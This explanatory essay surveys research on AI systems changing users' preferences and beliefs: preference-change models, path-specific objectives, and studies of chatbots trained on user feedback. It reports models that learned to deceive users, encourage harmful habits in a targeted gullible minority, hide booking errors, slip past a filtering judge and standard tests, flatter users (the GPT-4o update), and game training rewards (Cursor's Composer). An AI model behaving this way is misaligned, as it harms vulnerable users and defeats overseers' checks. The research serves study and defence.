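In the paper's example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, but would agree in every state that staying undecided is worst, so ParetoUD lets the assistant encourage either one. For Bob, it permits only inaction, because every exposure leaves natural Bob worse off. The same veto could block most useful influence on anyone who might come to dislike it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if only inaction qualifies, designers should consider whether to build the system.

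### The same numbers with a different story

Most people will think the agent should leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues then describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge −100 and being left alone +10. A nudge leaves her energized, and she then rates nudges +100 and being left alone −100, even when she imagines being tired again.

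Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's, and the agent's actions have the same effects. But many people who would protect Bob from conversion would want the trainer to nudge Diana, or would at least hesitate. An objective that depends only on the mathematical structure must treat them alike. The agent converts Bob and gets Diana off the couch if it optimizes real-time reward, and does neither if it optimizes ParetoUD.

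One reply is that the model leaves out the facts that distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Converted Bob probably has false beliefs, while energized Diana still knows everything she knew before. Designers could represent beliefs separately from preferences and score content by what Bob would want if his beliefs were accurate. This might settle Bob's case but not Diana's, because neither her tired nor her energized preferences rest on a factual mistake. She may have good reasons for wanting to be left alone, and a trainer that ignores them could be paternalistic.

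Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on leaving morally relevant facts out of the description, but they doubt that designers could include them all. Designers of a narrow product may not need to. For example, the designers of an exercise app can decide that the view a customer holds when energized should count, and tell customers so. But a general assistant influences its users' hobbies, politics and travel plans, and no one can examine every such case in advance.

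### Shortening the horizon

Designers could try to remove the agent's incentive to change people's preferences, rather than decide which changes are good. The simplest way is to shorten the horizon over which the agent optimizes, but Carroll and colleagues explain why this reduces some kinds of influence and makes others worse.

A shorter horizon limits what an agent can learn to do, since it can't discover a ten-step plan if training ends after five steps. It also leaves less time to make up for the reward initially lost by influencing someone. If Bob gave the first exposure −1,000 instead of −100, converting him would start to increase total reward at 13 steps instead of three. With a long enough horizon, even a very large initial loss doesn't prevent influence. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple class of DR-MDPs with two evaluating states and a permanent change between them.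 If the person's average score per step can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, real-time reward favours the change once the horizon is long enough.

Some influence, such as clickbait, gets an immediate click but later leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations. An agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't account for that loss, while one with a longer horizon can learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon could also let a recommender learn to form addictive habits in users.

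No simple rule connects the horizon to the incentive to influence. In one of the paper's constructed examples, the incentive exists only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In another, deliberately contrived example, it exists for every odd horizon and no even one.

Designers may also misjudge how far ahead their system effectively plans. A recommender that picks whichever video has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session makes one choice at a time and does no explicit planning. But if its operators keep retraining it on the results of its own choices, each round improves its predictions and therefore its policy. Carroll and colleagues show that, with accurate enough predictions, this process converges on the policy that long-horizon RL would find. Real platforms change constantly and their predictions are imperfect, so they may never get close to that policy.

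### Ignoring reward gained through the user

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) keep the long horizon but leave out the reward an agent gains by changing the person. They divide the agent's surroundings into an ordinary part and a delicate part, $Z$. A part is delicate if the right reward for it is hard to specify and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are one example.

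The path-specific objective counts only effects on reward that do not pass through $Z$, so a recommender gets credit for finding a better video but not for changing what the user likes. To evaluate an action $a$, designers calculate

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

which is the total reward from taking $a$ and then following policy $\pi$, with $Z$ set to the values it would have had after a default action, $\bar a$. In this calculation the agent can't gain anything by changing $Z$, because $Z$ develops in the same way whatever the agent does.

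Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them and earns 10. The path-specific agent evaluates the push as if the person were still on the short path, in which case that path earns nothing. It therefore has no incentive to push and takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path and has no incentive to pull them out.

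The same indifference would matter for Bob. Suppose that at each decision the agent fixes $Z$ at Bob's current preferences. It would never convert him, since natural Bob rates exposure at −100. But if a friend converted him, the agent would start showing him conspiracy content because he would then rate it at +100. This would keep him converted, even though the agent has no incentive to keep him that way.

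This approach is safe only if $Z$ is what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that side effects on $Z$ are unlikely to do harm when the agent isn't trying to change it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already face influences from many directions. Users' interests were not stable in their recommender experiment, which used Krueger and colleagues' simulation, where people become more interested in whatever they see. Three versions of the path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time, but none stopped it, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

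Measurement is also a problem. Beyond a single step, no experiment can identify the effect that the objective requires, so designers have to rely on a simulation or on assumptions about how the person would have developed. Carroll and colleagues respond to the stability problem by defining incentives more broadly. They say an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's evaluating states develop differently than they would under inaction, even as a side effect. This definition covers the drift in the recommender experiment but doesn't provide a way to prevent it.

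### Choosing for a later self

Philosophers studied this problem long before AI assistants existed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who will inherit land and plans to give it to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that only his wife can revoke and makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he later asks her to. Alice puts her assistant in much the same position as the nobleman's wife.

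Parfit also discussed the theory that people should act on their present aims, without giving special weight to aims they will have later. Carroll and colleagues see initial reward as its rough counterpart. Parfit considered judging a whole life from no particular point in time, but rejected this as impractical because every judgement is made at some point in that life. The designers of an assistant that serves someone for years face the same difficulty, since they have to decide which points in that person's life should count.

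In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves and taking a weighted average of what they value. He explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves I* that he faced this problem when deciding whether to adopt a child. He realized that his current values might favour staying child-free, while the values he would have as a parent might favour adoption.

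Suppose a simplified version of this method gives converted Bob's scores a weight of $w$ and natural Bob's a weight of $1-w$. Each exposure is then worth $200w - 100$, and each step of doing nothing is worth $10 - 110w$. Exposure is better when $w$ is above about 0.35, so giving both selves equal weight would lead the agent to convert him. Giving converted Bob less weight requires a further reason, and the most natural one is that the agent made him that way. Carroll and colleagues consider the approach a significant step forward, but note that choosing the weights is difficult and that reconsidering them at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans.

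The literature on nudging (steering people's choices without forcing them) offers simpler tests. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterwards that it left them better off. Converted Bob would approve, so this test has the same weakness as final reward. Pettigrew instead requires people to judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it happens. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as generalizing Pettigrew's test to policies with many steps.

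Agreement beforehand is harder to define for people who want to acquire values they lack. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls them aspirants in *Aspiration* (2018). A student might take a music appreciation class because she senses that classical music is worth loving, although she doesn't love it yet. Her present tastes can't fully justify the effort, and she can't yet appreciate the reasons she will have later. Callard's book defends aspiration as rational, although Carroll and colleagues list her among those who see no rational basis for decisions that change the self. The student acts on reasons she knows she only partly understands and expects to understand better as she learns.

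An assistant that served only the student's initial tastes would play her pop songs. ParetoUD would let it teach her if her initial self gave the lessons a high enough score, but that score would be a guess about something she can't yet judge. Unlike Bob, she wants the change before it happens and works towards it herself. Diana is in between. If she had signed up for the trainer on a day when she felt energetic, that would be some evidence that she wanted it to overrule her when she was tired.

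### Preferences about being influenced

The student's wish to love music and Alice's wish for her assistant to refuse her are meta-preferences, meaning preferences about one's own preferences and how they change. A DR-MDP can represent them only indirectly, through the scores people give to the agent's actions. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the DR-MDP so that people can evaluate changes from one evaluating state to another.

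In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, making this the most disliked kind of behaviour. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias introduced by designers, companies or governments. Their answers concern AI that openly tries to persuade, so it is less clear what they would think of a tutor, or of a feed that changes their tastes as a side effect.

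*Constructive Alignment* turns meta-preferences into limits on which policies a system may use. It objects that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, because inaction always satisfies it. This overstates the problem, because inaction is always unambiguously desirable but isn't Pareto efficient when another option is better by every standard, as in Taylor's case. The objection is still fair in practice, since people rarely agree with all their possible selves.

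In place of agreement between all possible selves, the paper proposes several limits, including

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t D_{\text{coh}}(\theta_t, s_t) \le \varepsilon_{\text{coh}} \qquad\qquad D_{\text{refl}}(\tau; \theta_T) \le \varepsilon_{\text{refl}}$$

The first limit caps the conflict among a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values, added up over time. The second caps how much the person would regret the whole course of events, $\tau$, looking back from their final state, $\theta_T$. Designers choose the tolerances, $\varepsilon$. These limits would rule out an assistant that fed Alice's cravings while she still cared about her health, because her wants and values would conflict.

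They would not necessarily protect Bob, because once converted he looks back with approval, and his wants and values may fit together. His protection would have to come from the paper's separate limit on how far a system may move someone's preferences. That limit would also apply to the music student, unless her wish to change could raise it.

Meta-preferences can also change. The economist David George argued that most changes affect what people want but not their views about those wants, so the views can still serve as a standard. This may hold for someone who takes up smoking and wishes they hadn't, but it is less certain for someone who talks to an assistant every day. An assistant that made Alice care less about her health could also make her less concerned about being influenced, and she would then see no reason to hold it to her original instruction.

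## Language models trained on their users' approval

Companies have usually trained chatbots on the judgments of paid annotators, but they also train them on users' reactions. A user's thumbs-up costs the company nothing and reflects what that user likes. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration of the effects of such training. The researchers trained language models on ratings from simulated users and found that the models learned feedback gaming, which means getting good ratings through harmful behavior such as deception.

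### Simulated users and their ratings

The researchers built four settings and used another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to write about 128,000 opening situations for them.

| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user is tempted by a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The user wants a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see | Claim success, ignore the error or cast doubt on the trip |
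| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Politics | The user's question reveals their political views | Agree strongly, however extreme the views |

A separate language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The reward was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by how likely the rating model was to give each one:

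$$r = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k)$$

If the rating model was equally likely to give a 6 or an 8, for example, the reward was 7. The rating model's instructions described what the user wanted. In the therapy setting, a user open to manipulation might want the chatbot to approve of their overspending, while another might want it to tell them to stop.

After each batch of conversations, the researchers treated the top-rated sixteenth as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. KTO suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't need two competing replies to the same message. The updated model held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

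The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training and behaved well at first, except in some of the advice conversations. Within a few rounds of training, it learned the behaviours in the table. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a lottery habit, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained model called the plan clever and explained how to do it unnoticed. Larger models from the Gemma 2 family also became more harmful.

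Some of these results depend heavily on the set-up. In the booking setting, the researchers told the chatbot in its instructions that users wouldn't know about an error unless it told them, and they told the rating model that users dislike errors. The experiment therefore shows that the chatbot learned to exploit an opportunity the researchers had described, which is easier than discovering one. In the advice setting, users who took the harmful action then had a good experience and gave higher ratings, which Williams and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

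The conversations were also only one or two turns long, so the influence the researchers found was the kind that was rewarded immediately. They tried up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to show whether longer conversations make the behaviour worse.

### Targeting two users in a hundred

Few people who ask a therapist for help with gambling would approve of a reply that encouraged them to gamble, so Williams and colleagues made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The model received notes on each user that described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

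An invented example shows why training on users' approval favours encouraging only the users whose approval can be gamed. Suppose these gameable users rate encouragement 9 and sensible advice 3, while everyone else rates encouragement 2 and sensible advice 8. If 2% of users are gameable, giving everyone sensible advice gets an average rating of 7.90, and encouraging everyone gets 2.14. Encouraging only the gameable users and giving everyone else sensible advice gets 8.02, the highest average possible.

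A company tracking the average rating would see it rise by 0.12 points and might conclude that the model had improved. A reviewer reading 100 random conversations would find, on average, two harmful ones. Standard tests could miss the problem entirely, because their prompts may contain no sign that the user is gameable.

Williams and colleagues ran their models through public tests of toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as it had before training, and models trained only on gameable users often scored no worse. One of the sycophancy tests checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a wrong one, which has little to do with encouraging someone to gamble.

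With the invented ratings, encouragement improves the expected rating only when a user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a single clue makes that likely enough only if it is more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. The notes on users provided clues this strong, but the clues didn't have to concern gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it did with notes describing users as gullible, perhaps because that description had made it more careful.

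When gameable users and other users began with identical messages and notes, the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Because its clues were less reliable, the model also behaved harmfully toward people who had never rewarded such behavior.

### Safety training and a judge

Companies rarely train on user ratings alone, so Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. One mixed existing examples of safe and unsafe replies into the training data. Even when these examples made up 75% of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour. They did improve the model's scores on the public tests, which could make a developer more confident in a model that was still harmful.

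The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge often missed this, although it could see the error and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. Filtering removes the tactics a judge recognizes, and training then reinforces whichever remaining tactic users rate highest.

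Asking the trained therapy model to reason privately before replying almost never made it behave better. Its private reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. This reasoning is weak evidence of why the model acted as it did, because it may not reflect how the model reached its reply, and the researchers had instructed the model to keep looking for deeper motives.

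### The flattering GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, three days after finishing the rollout. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

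OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before release liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the training had rewarded.

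The episode doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, because OpenAI had changed several things at once. Sycophancy may also begin earlier in training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models before any training on human preferences, and another that could not reproduce this finding in OpenAI's models. OpenAI's account also doesn't describe targeting like that in Williams and colleagues' experiment. The company noticed the change within days, but it would probably have taken much longer to notice flattery that reached only a few users.

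### Training on hearts

Meta has published a more controlled test with real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Meta's Llama model partly on a prediction of whether users would react to a reply with a heart. They combined this prediction with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, then randomly assigned users to models that gave the heart reward no weight, a small weight or a larger one.

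The larger weight increased heart reactions by 28%, or about 28 more per 100,000 replies, since hearts are rare. The model's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell. With the smaller weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by 4%. The models became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The model with the larger weight also began ending conversations for no reason. People often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Training on real users' reactions can therefore make a model exploit a quirk in how they give feedback, though this is milder than encouraging an addiction and might even lead people to use the chatbot less. The heart reward also penalized some justified refusals, because people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a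 request.

### Rewarding what happens later

OpenAI's first response to its failed update was a plan to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The company wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But it is hard to find a later outcome that reflects whether the chatbot did someone good.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to predict 39 signals of how users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, would behave later, such as whether they would gain an insight or return within a few days. In simulated conversations, choosing replies by predicted return visits alone had little effect, because one reply barely changes the chance that someone comes back.

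In a study by Zhu and colleagues, choosing a chatbot's replies only to make users agree with it raised predicted return visits 95% as much as the researchers' preferred mix of 26 signals did. It also led simulated users to write shorter messages and reveal less about themselves. They expressed less distress, which the researchers attribute to reduced disclosure, not better wellbeing. Rewarding long messages instead led users to dwell on their troubles.

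Zhu and colleagues then trained a model on the mix and tested it for three weeks on real users, with about 6,700 in each group. The model raised the share who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points, and users also expressed more insight and positive feeling. But the researchers didn't measure symptoms, and some people may have returned because they had come to depend on the chatbot. Users also agreed with the chatbot more often, which could reflect a better working relationship or more flattery.

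Another approach, *RLHS* (2025), trains models on feedback that people give after seeing simulated consequences of the model's responses. For example, a user who has learned that their ticket doesn't exist will not reward the claim that the booking succeeded. Compared with ordinary training on human feedback, the method lowered people's immediate satisfaction but produced recommendations that served them better.

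Evidence from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, suggests that hindsight would help in some cases but not others. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. Anthropic reports that ratings fell below average when people appeared to have acted on Claude's judgements or scripts, and some who had sent messages it wrote for them said they regretted it. But people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept giving favourable ratings, so they would approve in hindsight too, like Bob after his conversion.

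### What the companies say they do

OpenAI said in 2025 that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch checks and block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when trials with users looked good. Anthropic says sycophancy has declined across generations of its models but has not disappeared. Anthropic's safeguards mostly examine one exchange at a time, so they can miss patterns that build up over many conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies did not reliably penalize potentially disempowering replies.

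The software company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on live use and treats each exploit as a bug report. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded cases with broken commands instead of penalizing them. Cursor fixed this by counting those cases as failures. According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor releases a new version every five hours, so it can correct mistakes quickly. But it has to notice an exploit before it can fix it. Broken commands appear in the software's records, while a user who is pleased with bad advice may never report a problem.

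### Gullible by design

The simplest objection to Williams and colleagues' experiment is that they created the weakness their models exploited. They instructed the rating model to reward encouragement and described the users as easy to convince. They also chose the 2% figure, so it can't be used to estimate how many real people would reward harmful advice. Anthropic found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 Claude conversations, but a vulnerable person may still dislike bad advice.

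The experiment does show that if such a minority exists and the model can identify its members, training can teach it to target them without affecting standard test scores. Real users' ratings suggest that some people reward, at least in the moment, replies that are bad for them, but none of the studies of deployed chatbots described here shows a model learning to single those people out. Cost and ethical problems kept Williams and colleagues from running their experiment on real users. They point instead to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

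Another objection is that flattery can earn a high rating without changing what the user wants. A gambler who enjoys being told to keep playing may already have wanted to hear it. Williams and colleagues partly accept this. They chose the term "gaming" because their models exploited flaws in how users gave ratings, and they reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as changes in values. Their therapy conversations ended after one reply, and the rating model's instructions fixed what each user wanted, so the experiment could not have detected a shift in preferences.

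The models still influenced beliefs and actions. The traveller without a ticket believes something false, and some of the simulated users who asked for advice did things they would otherwise have avoided. The gambler who asks for help also wants to stop, and repeated encouragement to gamble might weaken that preference. Finding out whether this happens in real people would require longer trials that measure what they want before and after.

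## A month of daily chatbot conversations and what people then preferred

Williams and colleagues gave their simulated gamblers fixed preferences, so they could not study how preferences change. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked real people whether they would rather confide in a human or a chatbot, before and after talking to one. Two experiments tested a single five-minute conversation, and a trial conducted with OpenAI tested 28 days of such conversations. The studies measure influence rather than steering, because no one rewarded the chatbots for changing people's answers.

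### Five minutes with a chatbot or a stranger

In the experiments, people recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with a chatbot or another participant. About two thirds chose the chatbot. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one or the other and told them which they would get. The chatbot was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. It had the same instructions as the human listeners, to be supportive and empathetic.

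Afterwards, people chose between an AI companion and a human stranger for their next significant emotional experience. Of the 529 people who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose the AI, compared with 45.5% of the 415 who had talked to a stranger. The first group's odds of choosing the AI were about 2.8 times as high. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again, whichever partner they had wanted at the start.

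Their counts, though, suggest that most of the gap between the groups came from people who moved towards choosing a human after talking to a stranger. In the AI group, 67.7% chose the AI before the conversation, and that share rose by only 2.4 percentage points. In the human group, the share choosing the AI fell from 62.2% to 45.5%. This comparison is rough, because the two questions were worded differently and no group went without a conversation. But it doesn't fit the simple explanation that five minutes with a chatbot draws people away from each other.

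People's beliefs changed in ways that help explain their choices. After talking to a stranger, they rated humans 1.23 points less judgmental on a seven-point scale than they had expected. After talking to the AI, they rated it 1.07 points more supportive and 0.52 points less judgmental. Expected support and expected judgment had been the two strongest predictors of whom people initially chose.

Only the people who had wanted the AI clearly rated it above the human listeners. A language model scored the AI's replies for empathy, and the scores showed no difference between replies to people who had wanted the AI and replies to people who hadn't. The human listeners were ordinary participants who wrote about 15 words per message, compared with the AI's 57. A friend or a therapist would be a harder comparison for the AI.

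### Twenty-eight days of ChatGPT

In the longer trial, 981 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. Shi and colleagues randomly assigned them to daily prompts on personal topics, daily prompts on non-personal topics, or conversations about anything they liked. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would choose a chatbot, a human online or a human in person for venting or talking about personal issues. They could pick more than one or say they had no preference. In this trial, "human" could mean a close friend as well as a stranger.

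| Conversation topic | Would choose a chatbot, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Across all participants, both changes were small, at 0.12 standard deviations, but the differences between groups were larger. After adjusting for starting preferences, the odds of choosing a chatbot at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group. The personal group's odds of choosing a human were 0.56 times those of the non-personal group. The open-ended group did not move away from humans significantly more than the non-personal group did.

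The open-ended group moved towards chatbots almost as much as the personal group, although only 9.6% of its conversations were mainly emotional support, compared with 43.1% in the personal group. This complicates the paper's summary, which says that preferences shifted only when conversations turned personal. Perhaps a little emotional conversation is enough to shift preferences, or perhaps people who choose their own topics come to like chatbots for other reasons. Open-ended use is the closest of the conditions to how people use ChatGPT at home.

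The personal group started out 11 points more inclined towards chatbots than the non-personal group, and random assignment seldom produces a difference that large between groups of roughly 330 people. Dropout may explain the gap. The analysis covers 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled, and those who were comfortable telling a chatbot about their lives may have been more likely to keep doing it every day. Adjusting for starting preferences corrects for the gap, but not for other differences between those who stayed and those who left.

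People whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end, with the odds roughly doubling for each extra standard deviation of validation. But people who share more of their problems receive more validation, and they may share more because they are already starting to like the chatbot. The trial also had no group that spent five minutes a day confiding in a person. The shorter experiments suggest that such a group's preferences might have shifted towards humans.

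### New information or new wants

Someone who finds out that a chatbot is a better listener than they thought has a good reason to choose it more often, and their values need not have changed at all. A simple model of choice separates the two possibilities:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{human})}{P(\text{AI})} = c + \sum_j w_j\,(h_j - a_j)$$

Here $h_j$ and $a_j$ are a person's ratings of humans and of the AI on some quality $j$, such as supportiveness, and $w_j$ is how much that quality matters to them. The constant $c$ is any preference for humans that the ratings don't explain. Shi and colleagues fitted a model of this form to people's choices before the conversation. Learning changes the ratings, and a change in values changes $w_j$ or $c$.

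Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives support and freedom from judgment a weight of 1 each, and that $c$ is 0. They rate humans 1.5 points above the AI on support and half a point below it on not judging. The sum is 1, which gives a 73% chance of choosing a human. A conversation then raises their rating of the AI by 1 point on support and half a point on not judging, close to the average changes in the experiments. The sum falls to −0.5 and the chance of choosing a human falls to 38%. They would now probably choose the AI, although they still give support and freedom from judgment the same weights.

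The experiments can't show whether the weights changed too, because people rated how much each quality mattered only before the conversation. Afterwards, they rated only the listener they had been given. For the 28-day trial, the paper reports choices but no such ratings.

A better design would collect all the ratings and weights at both times. It would also ask people whether they would choose a friend or a chatbot if both were certain to understand them equally well. Learning how well chatbots listen shouldn't change that answer, so a shift would suggest that people had come to want something different. Another group could learn how well chatbots listen without the month of use, from a single conversation or from accurate reports of other people's experiences. If that group shifted just as far, learning alone could explain the result.

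Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report two trials in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They "steered" a Llama model by adjusting a pattern in its internal activity, making five versions that ranged from one that acted cold and formal to one that acted warm and eager for a relationship. In one trial, 2,028 UK adults talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation, and 87% of them completed the final study a month later.

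In the first conversation of the four-week trial, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. The sadness people felt when conversations ended grew by about 2 points a week, and grew faster with the warm versions. Those versions also made people more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as wanting becoming separate from liking, as can happen in addiction. They found no discernible benefit to people's psychological or social health.

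If people had only been learning how enjoyable the chatbot was, they should have wanted it less as they enjoyed it less. The result is therefore better evidence that their wants changed than a shift in choices alone would be. But the sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access, and some of it may have been ordinary regret at the end of a routine. Ratings of the chatbot's helpfulness stayed level, so people could also have wanted to keep it because it was useful, even though it was no longer exciting.

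### Flattery and the company of other people

People can also learn false things from a chatbot. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week study of 1,364 US adults. Most had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a chatbot that either affirmed their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, and the rest used no chatbot. The researchers chose dilemmas in which uncritical approval could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship.

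People who used the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. The difference was 0.2 standard deviations (p = 0.022), on a measure the researchers had planned as exploratory. They detected no accompanying drop in time spent with others. The flattering chatbot also narrowed, by 0.37 points, the gap between how inclined people were to ask an AI for advice and how inclined they were to ask friends and family.

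Participants who used the flattering chatbot did not feel significantly less understood by other people. But they felt almost as understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 for the neutral chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that this narrower gap accounts for 41% of the effect on satisfaction. They did not vary the gap directly, so the estimate is valid only if nothing else affected both the gap and satisfaction.

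In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single flattering conversation made participants expect that a friend, relative or romantic partner would take more effort to understand them, an effect of 0.18 standard deviations. Participants were also more likely to feel they had already talked the matter through.

The chatbot had instructions to agree with its users, so feeling understood by it was poor evidence that it had understood anything. Anyone who came to rely on it for that reason would be acting on a mistake, and trying the alternatives doesn't seem to correct it. When 500 people sampled all three styles without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who did were especially likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say its advice was the most useful.

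### Suggestions that change the writer's view

Writing assistants can influence people without any conversation. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that favoured one side, and this affected both the opinions they expressed in the post and those they gave in a survey afterwards.

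Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up in *Science Advances* with two experiments on 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, people wrote about standardized testing while an autocomplete tool suggested phrases in favour of it. On a five-point scale, their views ended up nearly half a point closer to the suggested position than those of people who wrote unaided. Views also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions.

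This experiment also tested whether people changed their views just by learning the AI's arguments. Another group read a list of those arguments before writing without autocomplete, and their views moved less. If the content of the arguments alone had changed people's minds, reading the list should have worked about as well. However, a list is easy to skim, while suggestions keep appearing as someone types, so the autocomplete group may have taken in more of the arguments.

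The other experiment measured people's opinions on topics such as fracking and the death penalty weeks before they wrote about them. Views again moved towards the tool's side, while the control group's did not. Most people thought the suggestions were balanced and denied that the tool had influenced them. Warning people about the tool's bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference. The experiments measured attitudes only in the short term, so they don't show whether the new views lasted.

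### Detectors that look for tactics

Software might be able to detect influence that people don't notice. Several research groups have built detectors that flag manipulation in conversations. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the detectors' scores matched how far people's beliefs moved.

In one study, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as investing or loneliness. In four of the six conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim that was either benign or harmful, such as making the user more dependent on it. Before and after the conversation, people rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with a related statement. Ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points, in one direction or the other. People whose chatbot had a harmful aim had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief.

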